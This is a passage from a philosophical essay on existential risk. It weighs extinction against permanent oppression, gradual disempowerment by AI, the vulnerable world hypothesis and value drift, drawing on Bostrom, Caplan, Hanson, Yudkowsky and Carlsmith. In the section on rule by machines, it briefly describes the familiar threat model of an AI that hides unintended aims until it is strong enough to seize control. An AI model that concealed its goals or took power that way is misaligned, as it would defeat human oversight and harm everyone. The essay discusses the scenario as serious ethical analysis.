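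The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers that a project leaves untouched. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent of its size, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the danger, each year of life saved cost about 13 cents. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rose to $50, and when he also assumed that the programme affected only this century, it rose to $250. On their two lower estimates of the danger, it came to between $35,000 and $3.1 million. He assumed that the best global health charities can save a year of life for $100. At $250, the programme is a poor choice for a donor who could give to those charities instead, but many governments value a year of life at tens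 of thousands of dollars and should still be eager to fund it.

The third mistake is to assume that humanity will grow to fill whatever space it has. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has for decades been too low to sustain the population. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settles at 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe, whereas Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ is several hundred thousand times as large.

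Demographic trends rarely hold for thousands of years, and the critical essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even if an enormous population has only a 1 percent chance of arising, the expected number of lives falls only a hundredfold. Digital minds could also multiply without anyone bearing children. Thorstad notes that digital populations may be much more likely than human ones to expand, and leaves readers to decide whether that is a reason to put digital minds' safety ahead of ours.

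Population also affects Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. In *Summary thread*, which summarises their 2025 chapter, the economists Alexandrie and Eden point out that extinction deserves special priority over lesser catastrophes only if the population recovers at least partly from the lesser ones. If it does not, a disaster that kills 10 percent of people also removes 10 percent of future lives, and preventing it does as much long-term good per present life saved as preventing extinction. None of the three population models they examined guarantees recovery after a disaster that also destroys the same proportion of buildings, machines and natural resources.

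### Discounting

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive. At a rate of 1 percent a year, even a perfectly safe, endless future of equally good years would count for only about as much as a hundred present years.

Economists often assume some pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later, but most philosophers who have written on it find it hard to defend. Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The wound hurts as much as it would today, and the delay doesn't seem to excuse the carelessness. A better defence appeals to partiality. People may care more for their children than for strangers, and Mogensen has explored whether a generation may likewise favour those most closely related to it. This might justify giving less weight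 to each generation for several generations. It can hardly justify a weight that falls at the same rate forever, since people born in 5,000 years and in 50,000 years are equally strangers to us.

Critics of longtermism may not need pure time preference, which gives future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. A constant annual risk of extinction discounts the future in the same way. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put that risk at 0.1 percent a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at this rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

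This result is much weaker if the rate is uncertain. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. An annual risk of 0.01 percent gives a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years, and a risk of 0.1 percent gives almost none, so someone who finds the two rates equally likely should put the chance at about 18 percent. Averaging the rates first would wrongly give 0.4 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that over long periods the proper discount rate falls towards the lowest rate that anyone considers plausible. A rate of 0.01 percent still implies an expected future of only 10,000 years, so a billion-year future again needs some chance that the risk becomes almost zero.

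### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If the argument depends on small chances of an immense future, it is open to the charge of fanaticism. A view is fanatical if it implies that any certain benefit is worth giving up for any chance, however small, of a large enough benefit. Plain expected value reasoning is fanatical in this sense. By that reasoning, a government should let a million people die for a one-in-10³⁰ chance of creating 10⁴⁰ happy lives.

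Most people would refuse, but refusing is also hard to justify. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more happy year. She can exchange it for a ticket that offers ten times as many years with 0.999 times the probability. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. But after 50,000 trades she has about two chances in 10²² of an enormously long life, and will almost certainly die at once. To avoid this, she must either refuse a trade that multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny loss of probability, or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better. Both of these options are hard to accept, and so is making every trade, as Beckstead and Thomas intend.

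*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that accepting the long shot is the least bad option. Suppose we avoid fanaticism by capping how much value the world can contain. The value added by another happy life then depends on how close the world already is to the cap. To choose between a certain benefit and a long shot, people might first need to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant because nothing they do can affect the Egyptians.

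Wilkinson's argument shows that the objection has worse implications than it first seems to, but not that anyone should bet the public budget on one chance in 10³⁰. Much of the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on such bets. If the risk this century is near 20 percent and lasting safety has a 5 percent chance, a programme that lowers the risk by one percentage point isn't a long shot by the standards of public policy. A single donor has a far smaller effect. If $250 billion lowered the risk by one part in 10,000, a gift of $1,000 would lower it by four parts in ten trillion. But if she ignored chances that small, she would also have to ignore her share in saving the eight billion people now alive, and by the same rule most people shouldn't vote. It therefore seems better to assess the whole programme and then ask each person to contribute fairly.

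The objection does succeed against arguments that depend on a tiny chance of unlimited value. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* openly assumes fanaticism and claims that any chance of infinitely many happy minds gives the future infinite expected value, which outweighs everything else. A reader of the essay points out that the same chance would remain if people did something else, so every option would have infinite expected value and the calculation could not rank them.

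### People who may never exist

Every calculation so far has added up the lives of future people. On a person-affecting view, those lives don't count at all. Critics often explain this by saying that nobody has a claim to be created, whereas a living person has a claim not to be killed.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) develops this idea using the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing or allowing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many happy lives, end the only known rational life along with its culture and knowledge, make people suffer or die too soon, and leave them in despair as their projects lost their point, much as Scheffler described. In her view, only the last two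 give anyone grounds to reject a principle. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and the loss of civilisation matters in contractualism only through its effects on people. On this view, if everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered for it, extinction would not wrong anyone.

This position handles some cases better than a view on which only people now alive count. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste that will leak in three hundred years. The policy also changes who meets whom, so the people it poisons would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth having, the policy leaves them no worse off. Yet it looks plainly wrong, and a contractualist can explain why, because whoever lives near the site will have a claim not to be poisoned. This gives future people claims about how they live without giving anyone a claim to be born.

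The best reply is that wrongness is not the only thing that matters. Scanlon confined his theory to what people owe one another and allowed that other things have value. The disappearance of the last rational beings may be a great loss even if it wrongs nobody, as Frick's appeal to humanity's final value suggests. Most people also think that a child's certain misery would be a reason not to conceive it, although no child yet exists to have a claim. If possible suffering counts against creating someone, defenders of a claim-based view need to explain why possible happiness never counts in favour. They answer that the miserable child would exist to complain, while the happy child who is never conceived would not. This answer is coherent, but it will mainly persuade people who already think that something matters only if someone could complain about it.

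### What each objection leaves

We can compare the objections by asking how many years of civilisation at its present size would be worth as much as lowering an immediate risk of extinction by one percentage point.

| Assumption | Value of one percentage point |
|---|---|
| A billion safe years if humanity survives | 10 million years |
| A 5 percent chance of a billion safe years, otherwise 20 percent risk per century | about 500,000 years |
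| A one-in-a-million chance of a billion safe years, otherwise 20 percent risk per century | 15 years |
| 20 percent risk per century for ever | 5 years |
| Pure time preference of 1 percent a year, no later risk | 1 year |
| Only people now alive count | 0.4 years |

The last row assumes that each of eight billion people would lose forty years of life on average. Even on that assumption, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A government that valued a year of life at $50,000 should pay $250 billion for any programme that lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 64,000. A donor who could save a year of life for $100 elsewhere should want a reduction of nearly 0.8 of a percentage point for the same money.

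If only people now alive count, survival remains an urgent aim of public policy, but other goods can compete with it. A medical technology that gave each of them four-tenths of a year more life, or about five months, as good as the rest of their lives, would balance a 1 percent risk of killing them all.

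## Is enslavement or permanent oppression as bad as extinction?

The calculations so far have mostly treated extinction as the loss to avoid. Permanent domination is harder to classify because people survive it, but *The Precipice* groups it with extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord calls it an unrecoverable dystopia, a world whose civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Such a dystopia is an existential catastrophe because no later generation can undo it.

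According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, Ord also sorts dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, like the Party in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but nobody can get out of it. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system, which can only happen if something has gone wrong with their values.

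### How tyrannies have ended

Whether domination could last for ever is a question of fact, and history offers few cases to judge by. The economist Bryan Caplan examined totalitarian governments in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Such governments try to remake human nature, and they control the police, the press and the economy to do so. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asked whether they were bound to fail or whether the world was lucky.

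Orwell listed four ways for a ruling group to fall: foreign conquest, mass revolt, a strong and discontented middle group, and loss of self-confidence. Conquest ended Nazi Germany, where Hitler faced no serious internal opposition. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors softened the systems they left behind. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. Popular misery seems to have had little to do with these reforms. Both regimes were secure while they were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

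Caplan thinks the new leaders moderated mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials saw that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out such knowledge, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas either. Eventually it falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

Future technology could remove each of these causes. If doctors could keep a dictator healthy indefinitely, the regime would rarely face a succession. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics before they rose to the top of the party, while genetic engineering could ensure that few were born. New drugs might make everyone else docile. Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer, because ordinary dissidents were never the main threat to it. The greatest danger he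 sees is a political one, a totalitarian world government. It would have no neighbours to conquer it or show its officials a better life, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, it would be 3 percent if parents were free to decide how to use the screening, and 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively. Caplan admits that these are guesses based on very few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case. Some critics of Orwell also think that technology weakens tyranny rather than strengthening it, because photocopiers and fax machines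 helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise. Even a tyranny that lasted a thousand years could eventually end, so it might not be an existential catastrophe.

Longer lives are also one of the main benefits people hope to get from technology. Caplan says it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk of murder by the secret police in a thousand years. He recommends leaving individuals free to use the new technologies and watching closely what governments do with them.

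### Rule by people, by machines or by nobody

A human tyrant depends on soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can delay orders, and people who grow the food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that automated police and armies would weaken this dependence, because machines could carry out orders that people would refuse, and could predict a revolt and stop it before it spread. Such machines would also let a ruler manage with fewer officials, the group that lost faith in the cases Caplan studied.

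In the scenario that AI risk researchers have discussed most, an AI system has aims its makers did not intend, hides them until it is strong enough, and then suddenly seizes control. Such a ruler would not grow old or need human supporters. It would probably not need human workers either, so literal enslavement seems less likely than extinction or survival on whatever terms the system allowed.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which nobody seizes power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Firms have to please consumers, most of whom have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition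 pushes every firm to adopt it, even those whose owners would prefer not to. Wages then shrink, and ordinary buyers lose influence over what the economy produces.

The change would also affect governments. Most need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. The paper compares a state that lives on taxes from AI companies with oil states, whose rulers can ignore the public because they don't depend on its taxes. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. An ideology that machines can spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

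The paper argues that having a democratic government share out the wealth would shift the problem rather than solve it. Citizens who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state, while the state gains leverage over them. Companies that profit from automation will also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

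In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people remain well off and may grow richer, but they no longer decide where their civilisation is going. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure even necessities, because machines outbid them for land and energy. The paper counts both as disasters, since even in relative disempowerment humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential. Someone who cares mainly about fun may disagree about relative disempowerment, particularly if it comes with the engaging virtual worlds and safe, pleasant drugs that the paper imagines. But nothing would guarantee that comfort, because people who produce nothing and cannot resist would live well only as long as the system happened to provide for them.

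This mechanism is plausible, but it rests on extrapolation. Many rich countries treat retired people generously even though they produce little and cannot strike. But retired people can vote, and most have working relatives who would object if the government let them starve, so their treatment is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody's work were needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios share the assumption that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled while firms and armies still needed many people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

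### Could survival be worse than extinction?

Caplan warns against ranking tyranny well below extinction just because most people survive it. Three quarters of Cambodia's population survived three years of the Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate per head of any totalitarian regime, but he suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction".

Whether permanent oppression is as bad as extinction depends heavily on whose lives count. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, while tyranny would leave most of them living, and probably few of Stalin's subjects would have chosen death for themselves and their children. The answer changes if all future lives count. Bostrom's more cautious estimate was that 10²³ biological people could live around other stars at any one time. A stagnant tyranny confined to Earth might hold 10¹⁰. Even if each of those lives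 were as bad as a life in the free future would be good, their misery would equal only a ten-trillionth of the happiness lost. Someone who adds up lives in this way should regard permanent tyranny on Earth as almost exactly as bad as extinction, because both would prevent nearly all the good lives that could have been lived.

Survival would be much worse than extinction if misery spread as far as happiness could have. Researchers call the danger of suffering on a cosmic scale an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor argue for taking it seriously in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They object that people usually imagine only extinction or utopia, when humanity might also survive and settle space in a way that involves enormous suffering. Extinction would not necessarily prevent this, since a machine that had replaced humanity might also spread through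 space and create suffering minds. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes between suffering that powerful beings inflict on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of their other projects, and suffering that arises in nature. A cruel world ruler who expanded into space could cause the first kind, but even a civilisation without cruel rulers could cause the second.

On this view, preventing extinction is not automatically good, because it also raises the chance that someone will settle space. Knutsson (2025) observes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one of these risks may increase another. How worried one should be depends on the probabilities and on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. If survival led to a flourishing future 95 percent of the time and a terrible one 5 percent of the time, it would still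 be worth having in expectation as long as the terrible future were less than 19 times as bad as the flourishing one was good. People who think the worst suffering is worse than that, or that no amount of happiness makes up for it, should work first on making the future less cruel. For others, the possibility of a terrible future is a reason to care about what kind of future humanity has, but hardly a reason to be indifferent to extinction.

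The most natural reason to think oppression is less bad than extinction is that oppressed people may one day be free. Soviet and Chinese rule softened after Stalin and Mao died, which gives this some support. If a world tyranny had a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, it would last a thousand years on average, or a millionth of a billion-year future. But that chance could change, and a regime that bred its subjects for obedience would be trying to reduce it to zero. Caplan also notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report approaching disasters, so humanity might die out before the regime fell. Since nobody can be sure in advance which oppression will be permanent, there is good reason to treat a likely tyranny as somewhat less bad than certain extinction. This does not show that oppression would still be better than extinction if it were permanent.

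Which policy is best can depend on these rankings. Suppose the future holds one of three outcomes: flourishing, worth 100; extinction, worth 0; or lasting oppression, whose value is disputed. Suppose also that the risk of extinction is 20 percent if the world keeps its separate countries, and that a world government would remove that risk. Caplan estimates the chance of a tyranny lasting a thousand years or more, which this example treats as permanent, at 0.1 percent with separate countries and 25 percent with a world government.

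| Value of lasting oppression | Expected value with separate countries | Expected value with a world government |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (half as good as flourishing) | 79.95 | 87.5 |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 79.9 | 75 |
| −100 (as bad as flourishing is good) | 79.8 | 50 |

The two policies are equally good when oppression is worth about 20. A one-in-five chance of eventual recovery would raise its value from 0 to that level if the recovery came early in a long future. The result also depends on the risk of extinction. If separate countries carried a 50 percent risk, the world government would be better even if oppression were as bad as flourishing is good.

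### When the protection is also a danger

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason to fear that the danger from separate countries could be that large. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and a technology can't be un-invented.

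His main example is nuclear weapons. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. In any large population a few people want to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it, and they would have destroyed many cities.

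The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people and governments act from a wide range of motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability.

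- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few malicious individuals or small groups can devastate civilisation.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. An example would be a world in which either nuclear power could safely wipe out the other's weapons by attacking first.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): very many people gain from an action that does a little harm each time and adds up to devastation.
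- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden danger, and even people who cooperated perfectly would go ahead with it by mistake. A physics experiment might start a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one user. He argues that halting all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research. A general defence therefore requires extremely effective policing within states and effective global governance.

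Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far the policing might go. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. Readers have often taken this for a proposal. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes the same point in his defence. In the paper, he writes that the strength of the case for such powers is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and he leaves open whether it outweighs the objections.

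The most serious objection is that such powers could create permanent oppression, which is itself an existential risk. Bostrom concedes that better social control could help despots survive, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end because nobody could try an alternative. This is Caplan's worst case, brought about by an effort to keep everyone safe. Caplan suggests that exaggerated fears of doom might be used to justify it, though he accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without drastic action.

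Caplan doubts that surveillance alone prolongs tyranny, so his history suggests that world government is the more dangerous part of the scheme. But he was thinking of a two-way television that catches dissidents. A device that recorded every private conversation of a senior official, with software to interpret it, might well find the secret sceptics on whom reform has depended. The two parts are also hard to separate, because if a single person could use a virus to kill billions, one country that refused to watch its citizens would leave everyone exposed.

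The case for these powers depends largely on how bad the black ball is. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. Fifteen percent of eight billion is 1.2 billion people, an unprecedented death toll. Humanity would probably recover from that, but it might never recover from a captured world government. So giving priority to existential risk doesn't straightforwardly justify accepting these powers as a defence against devastation in general. The case is much stronger under another version of the hypothesis that Bostrom mentions, in which the default result is existential catastrophe.

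Waiting for clear evidence of such a technology is also dangerous, because the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack and a surveillance system takes years to build. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that even this may make oppression more likely. A future ruler would only have to switch it on. Narrower measures carry much less of that risk. For example, he recommends that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines, and that some laboratories run background checks on staff. These measures would not stop every black ball, but they would lower the risk of an engineered plague without giving anyone the means to rule the world.

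## When is a change in human values a catastrophe?

Most people living under a tyranny would leave if they could, but people in what Ord calls a desired dystopia would choose to stay because something has gone wrong with their values. "Wrong" is hard to define here, because values have changed throughout history and people today are glad of many of these changes, such as the spread of opposition to slavery. Under Bostrom's definition, a change in values is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently and drastically reduces what the future could have been worth. Anyone applying this definition has to decide whose values to use when judging that worth.

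### Four ways in which values change

People sometimes change their values by reflecting on them. Suppose a woman learns how farms treat pigs, can't reconcile it with how she treats her dog, and gives up bacon. Her change is voluntary in the sense that matters most, because it came from her own concerns and from reasons she could examine, even though nobody can decide at will what to find convincing.

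Values also change through drift and selection, without anyone intending it. Children copy their elders imperfectly, and competition spreads whichever habits help a group to grow or win. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farming communities could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, although early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it wasn't a mistake, because humanity as a whole didn't choose it and had no way to refuse, even though each family may have planted its fields willingly.

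Sometimes one group deliberately changes the values of others who haven't chosen the change. A government might use propaganda, drugs or genetic engineering to make its subjects content. There is no sharp line between this and education, because parents also shape the values of children who cannot consent. One test is whether the method gives people reasons that they can later examine and reject. A school that teaches tolerance and allows argument passes this test, but a drug that makes people docile fails it even if they are grateful afterwards, because the drug also produced the gratitude. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis warned that a generation able to shape its successors' values at will would in effect rule everyone born after it.

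Finally, values can change without anyone changing their mind, if successors with other aims replace the people who hold the present values. Parents accept a slow form of this when they have children. The replacement is clearly involuntary if machines push aside people who would have refused. It can also be involuntary, less obviously, if people willingly hand over the future but are mistaken about what their successors care about.

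None of these senses of "involuntary" settles whether a change is a catastrophe. Nobody chose farming, yet cities, writing and medicine grew out of it. And a population could freely argue its way to a terrible ideology in small steps.

### The case for alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could kill everyone, made the best-known argument for alarm in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals, so his claim leaves room for values to change. He hopes for a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he thinks this will happen only if whoever shapes the future wants it to.

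Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine minds that have every human value but one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that enjoyed discovery and friendship but did not care whether they were real might fill its future with the feeling of having helped friends who did not exist. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he says he does not know whether that is possible.

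Whether losing one component ruins everything depends on how the components combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten components. If its value is the average of the scores, a future that scores zero on one component can still keep nine-tenths of its value. If its value is the product of the scores, that future is worth nothing, and one that falls a tenth short on every component keeps only 35 percent. Consciousness plausibly works like a factor in a product, because friendship and discovery seem to be worth little if nobody feels anything, but music probably doesn't. Yudkowsky says only that there is more than one component whose loss would ruin everything, and in *In Praise of Boredom* he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list. His imagined cases are good evidence of what readers value, but they can't show how likely any of these losses is.

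Yudkowsky's argument relies on the claim that a very intelligent mind need not be bored by endless repetition. He argues that repetition is pointless only by a standard such a mind lacks. Learning helps with almost any goal, but he doubts that this would make every capable mind keep seeking novelty, because most would explore until they found a good option and then mostly repeat it. This seems less convincing in a world that keeps changing, where a mind has to keep learning, though learning because it is useful is still different from enjoying it. His examples also assume that one set of values controls everything. If many groups divided up space, a possibility that *Beyond Existential Risk* considers, a group that lost its sense of boredom would waste only its own share.

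Bostrom feared that competition among digital minds would weed out play even if nobody built a defective mind. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) he suggested that people may have evolved to enjoy music, humour and sport partly because these show off qualities that are hard to fake. If minds could inspect one another's abilities directly, such displays would use up resources for no benefit. Minds might also hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until nothing conscious remained. Bostrom concluded that only a world able to act as a unit could steer this process, for example by taxing minds that only compete to support beings who live more as we would want.

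Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government might ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, or separate states might agree to do so. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their rivals. If competition always decides the outcome when all three conditions fail, then

P(nobody chooses the future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

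where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. At 50 percent each, the result is at least 12.5 percent. Assadi thinks it takes a set of highly confident beliefs to dismiss the danger. But at 20 percent each the bound falls to 0.8 percent, so moderate optimism about each condition is enough to make it small, provided that the optimism survives the failure of the others.

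Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries are rich enough to keep up practices that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the practices that suit any one stage. Assadi points out that if growth reached a limit, a rising population could push incomes back to subsistence, and slower technological change would give selection time to work, so stagnation would make this danger worse. He uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for the existential risk that a future shaped by competition may pose, because what spreads is not always good. But evolution largely produced the present world, which contains a great deal of good, and Assadi leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be.

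### Hanson and the fear of descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks arguments of this kind apply far too broadly. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023), he starts from the premises that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours even without AI, and that some people now alive may be at their mercy. Hanson hopes the older minds could retire and live off their investments, but he doesn't think this is assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years did before.

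He adds that if people in the past had understood what was coming, most would probably have voted against most of the changes. He therefore credits progress partly to widespread ignorance of the future. His main evidence is that the public rejected nuclear energy once people thought they could picture a nuclear future, which is weak support for a claim about all of history. A medieval peasant might be horrified by modern religion and sexual morals, but he would surely be delighted that nearly all children live to grow up.

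Hanson's argument shows that the horror of predecessors is poor evidence that a change in values is a catastrophe. The approval of successors is no better as evidence that it isn't, because people usually approve of the values they grew up with, and the inhabitants of a desired dystopia would too.

Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs are our descendants rather than our rivals. He uses "genes" to mean whatever passes on behavioural tendencies, which he thinks is now mostly culture in humans. He says that people are giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, love, art and law, and that the AIs will pass these on when they build their successors. He also says natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones. But what natural selection favours is no guide to what people should do, and people who use contraception already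 decline to follow it. The argument depends on whether the machines will really inherit love and laughter or only imitate them while that is useful to them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, in Hanson's paraphrase, that training a mind tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful, just as evolution gave little sign that people would come to like sucralose. They also think joyful minds are rare among those that training could produce. Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the same reasoning applies to any descendants whom culture or selection has changed. He suspects that joy is common, and that people might have a long time to react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they want.

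Human brains seem to limit how far culture can change our descendants, at least until people alter their own biology. Hanson thinks human desires are nearly as pliable as those of machines, but children in very different societies laugh, get bored and grow attached to whoever raises them. A reader of his 2023 post also pointed out that its list of differences between the AI scenario and ordinary cultural change omits the death of all humans.

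In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson asks a woman called Katja whether she would be horrified to discover that a wish for respect and status roughly explained her own behaviour. She answers that she fears a process that makes a number go up without experiencing anything. Discovering a shabby motive would leave her friendships and pleasures in place, whereas a world without consciousness would have none.

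### Hanson's own alarm

More recently, Hanson himself has come to fear one kind of value change. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that cultural evolution keeps a society progressing only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection between them, relative to how fast they drift and how fast their environment changes. He thinks the modern world no longer meets this condition. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he told an audience in 2024 that there are now far fewer cultures than a few centuries ago, and less famine and war to eliminate those that work badly. Cultures can then drift into habits that undermine them, such as people having too few children to replace themselves.

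This complicates Hanson's earlier position, in which he defended the right of descendants to be different. The two views are consistent if he judges values by whether they help a culture last, because he can then welcome changes that competition selects and fear changes that nothing selects. Hanson worries that selection is too weak to keep civilisation going, whereas Bostrom fears that it may one day be so strong that only beings without anything we prize survive. Both could be right about different periods. Whether a culture lasts is also a poor measure of how good its values are, as the health of early farmers suggests.

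A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* reports that Hanson would rather allow some drift in human values than have a civilisation that stays away from other stars for a billion years to prevent it.

### Carlsmith's answer to both

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to both Hanson and Yudkowsky in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He agrees with Hanson that being different is not wrong in itself. But people are right to fear and restrain some differences, such as a readiness to murder, and Hanson presumably agrees. Hanson expects AIs to be no more violent than humans, because designers will fit them to human roles and because laws and social pressure will constrain them. He also expects their values not to be very alien. Carlsmith asks whether that is true. If it isn't, Hanson's argument gives no reason to welcome a universe full of paperclips,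 Yudkowsky's standard example of a worthless goal.

Carlsmith challenges Yudkowsky by applying the fragility argument to human beings. If slightly wrong values ruin everything once a powerful mind pursues them without restraint, then other people's values are dangerous too, since any two people might not fully agree even after careful reflection. Anyone who followed this reasoning to the end would have grounds to take control of the future from everyone else, which Carlsmith treats as a warning about the reasoning. He looks instead to liberal norms (tolerance, cooperation and respect for other people's boundaries) that let those with different aims live together. A machine that kills people to make paperclips has a worthless goal, but it also does wrong by violating these norms, unlike a harmless paperclip collector.

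Carlsmith's proposal is a good answer where the different beings already exist and are willing to tolerate others in return. It helps less when people are deciding which beings to create, because nobody can ask a mind that doesn't exist yet what it would like to care about, and its makers cannot avoid shaping its values. Norms of tolerance also need some protection against those who would exploit them, so the proposal reduces the need for control but doesn't remove it.

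### Abolition as a slaveholder would have seen it

Imagine a Virginia planter in 1830 who believes that slavery is just. He learns that within 35 years the law will free the people he owns, and that his descendants will be ashamed of him.

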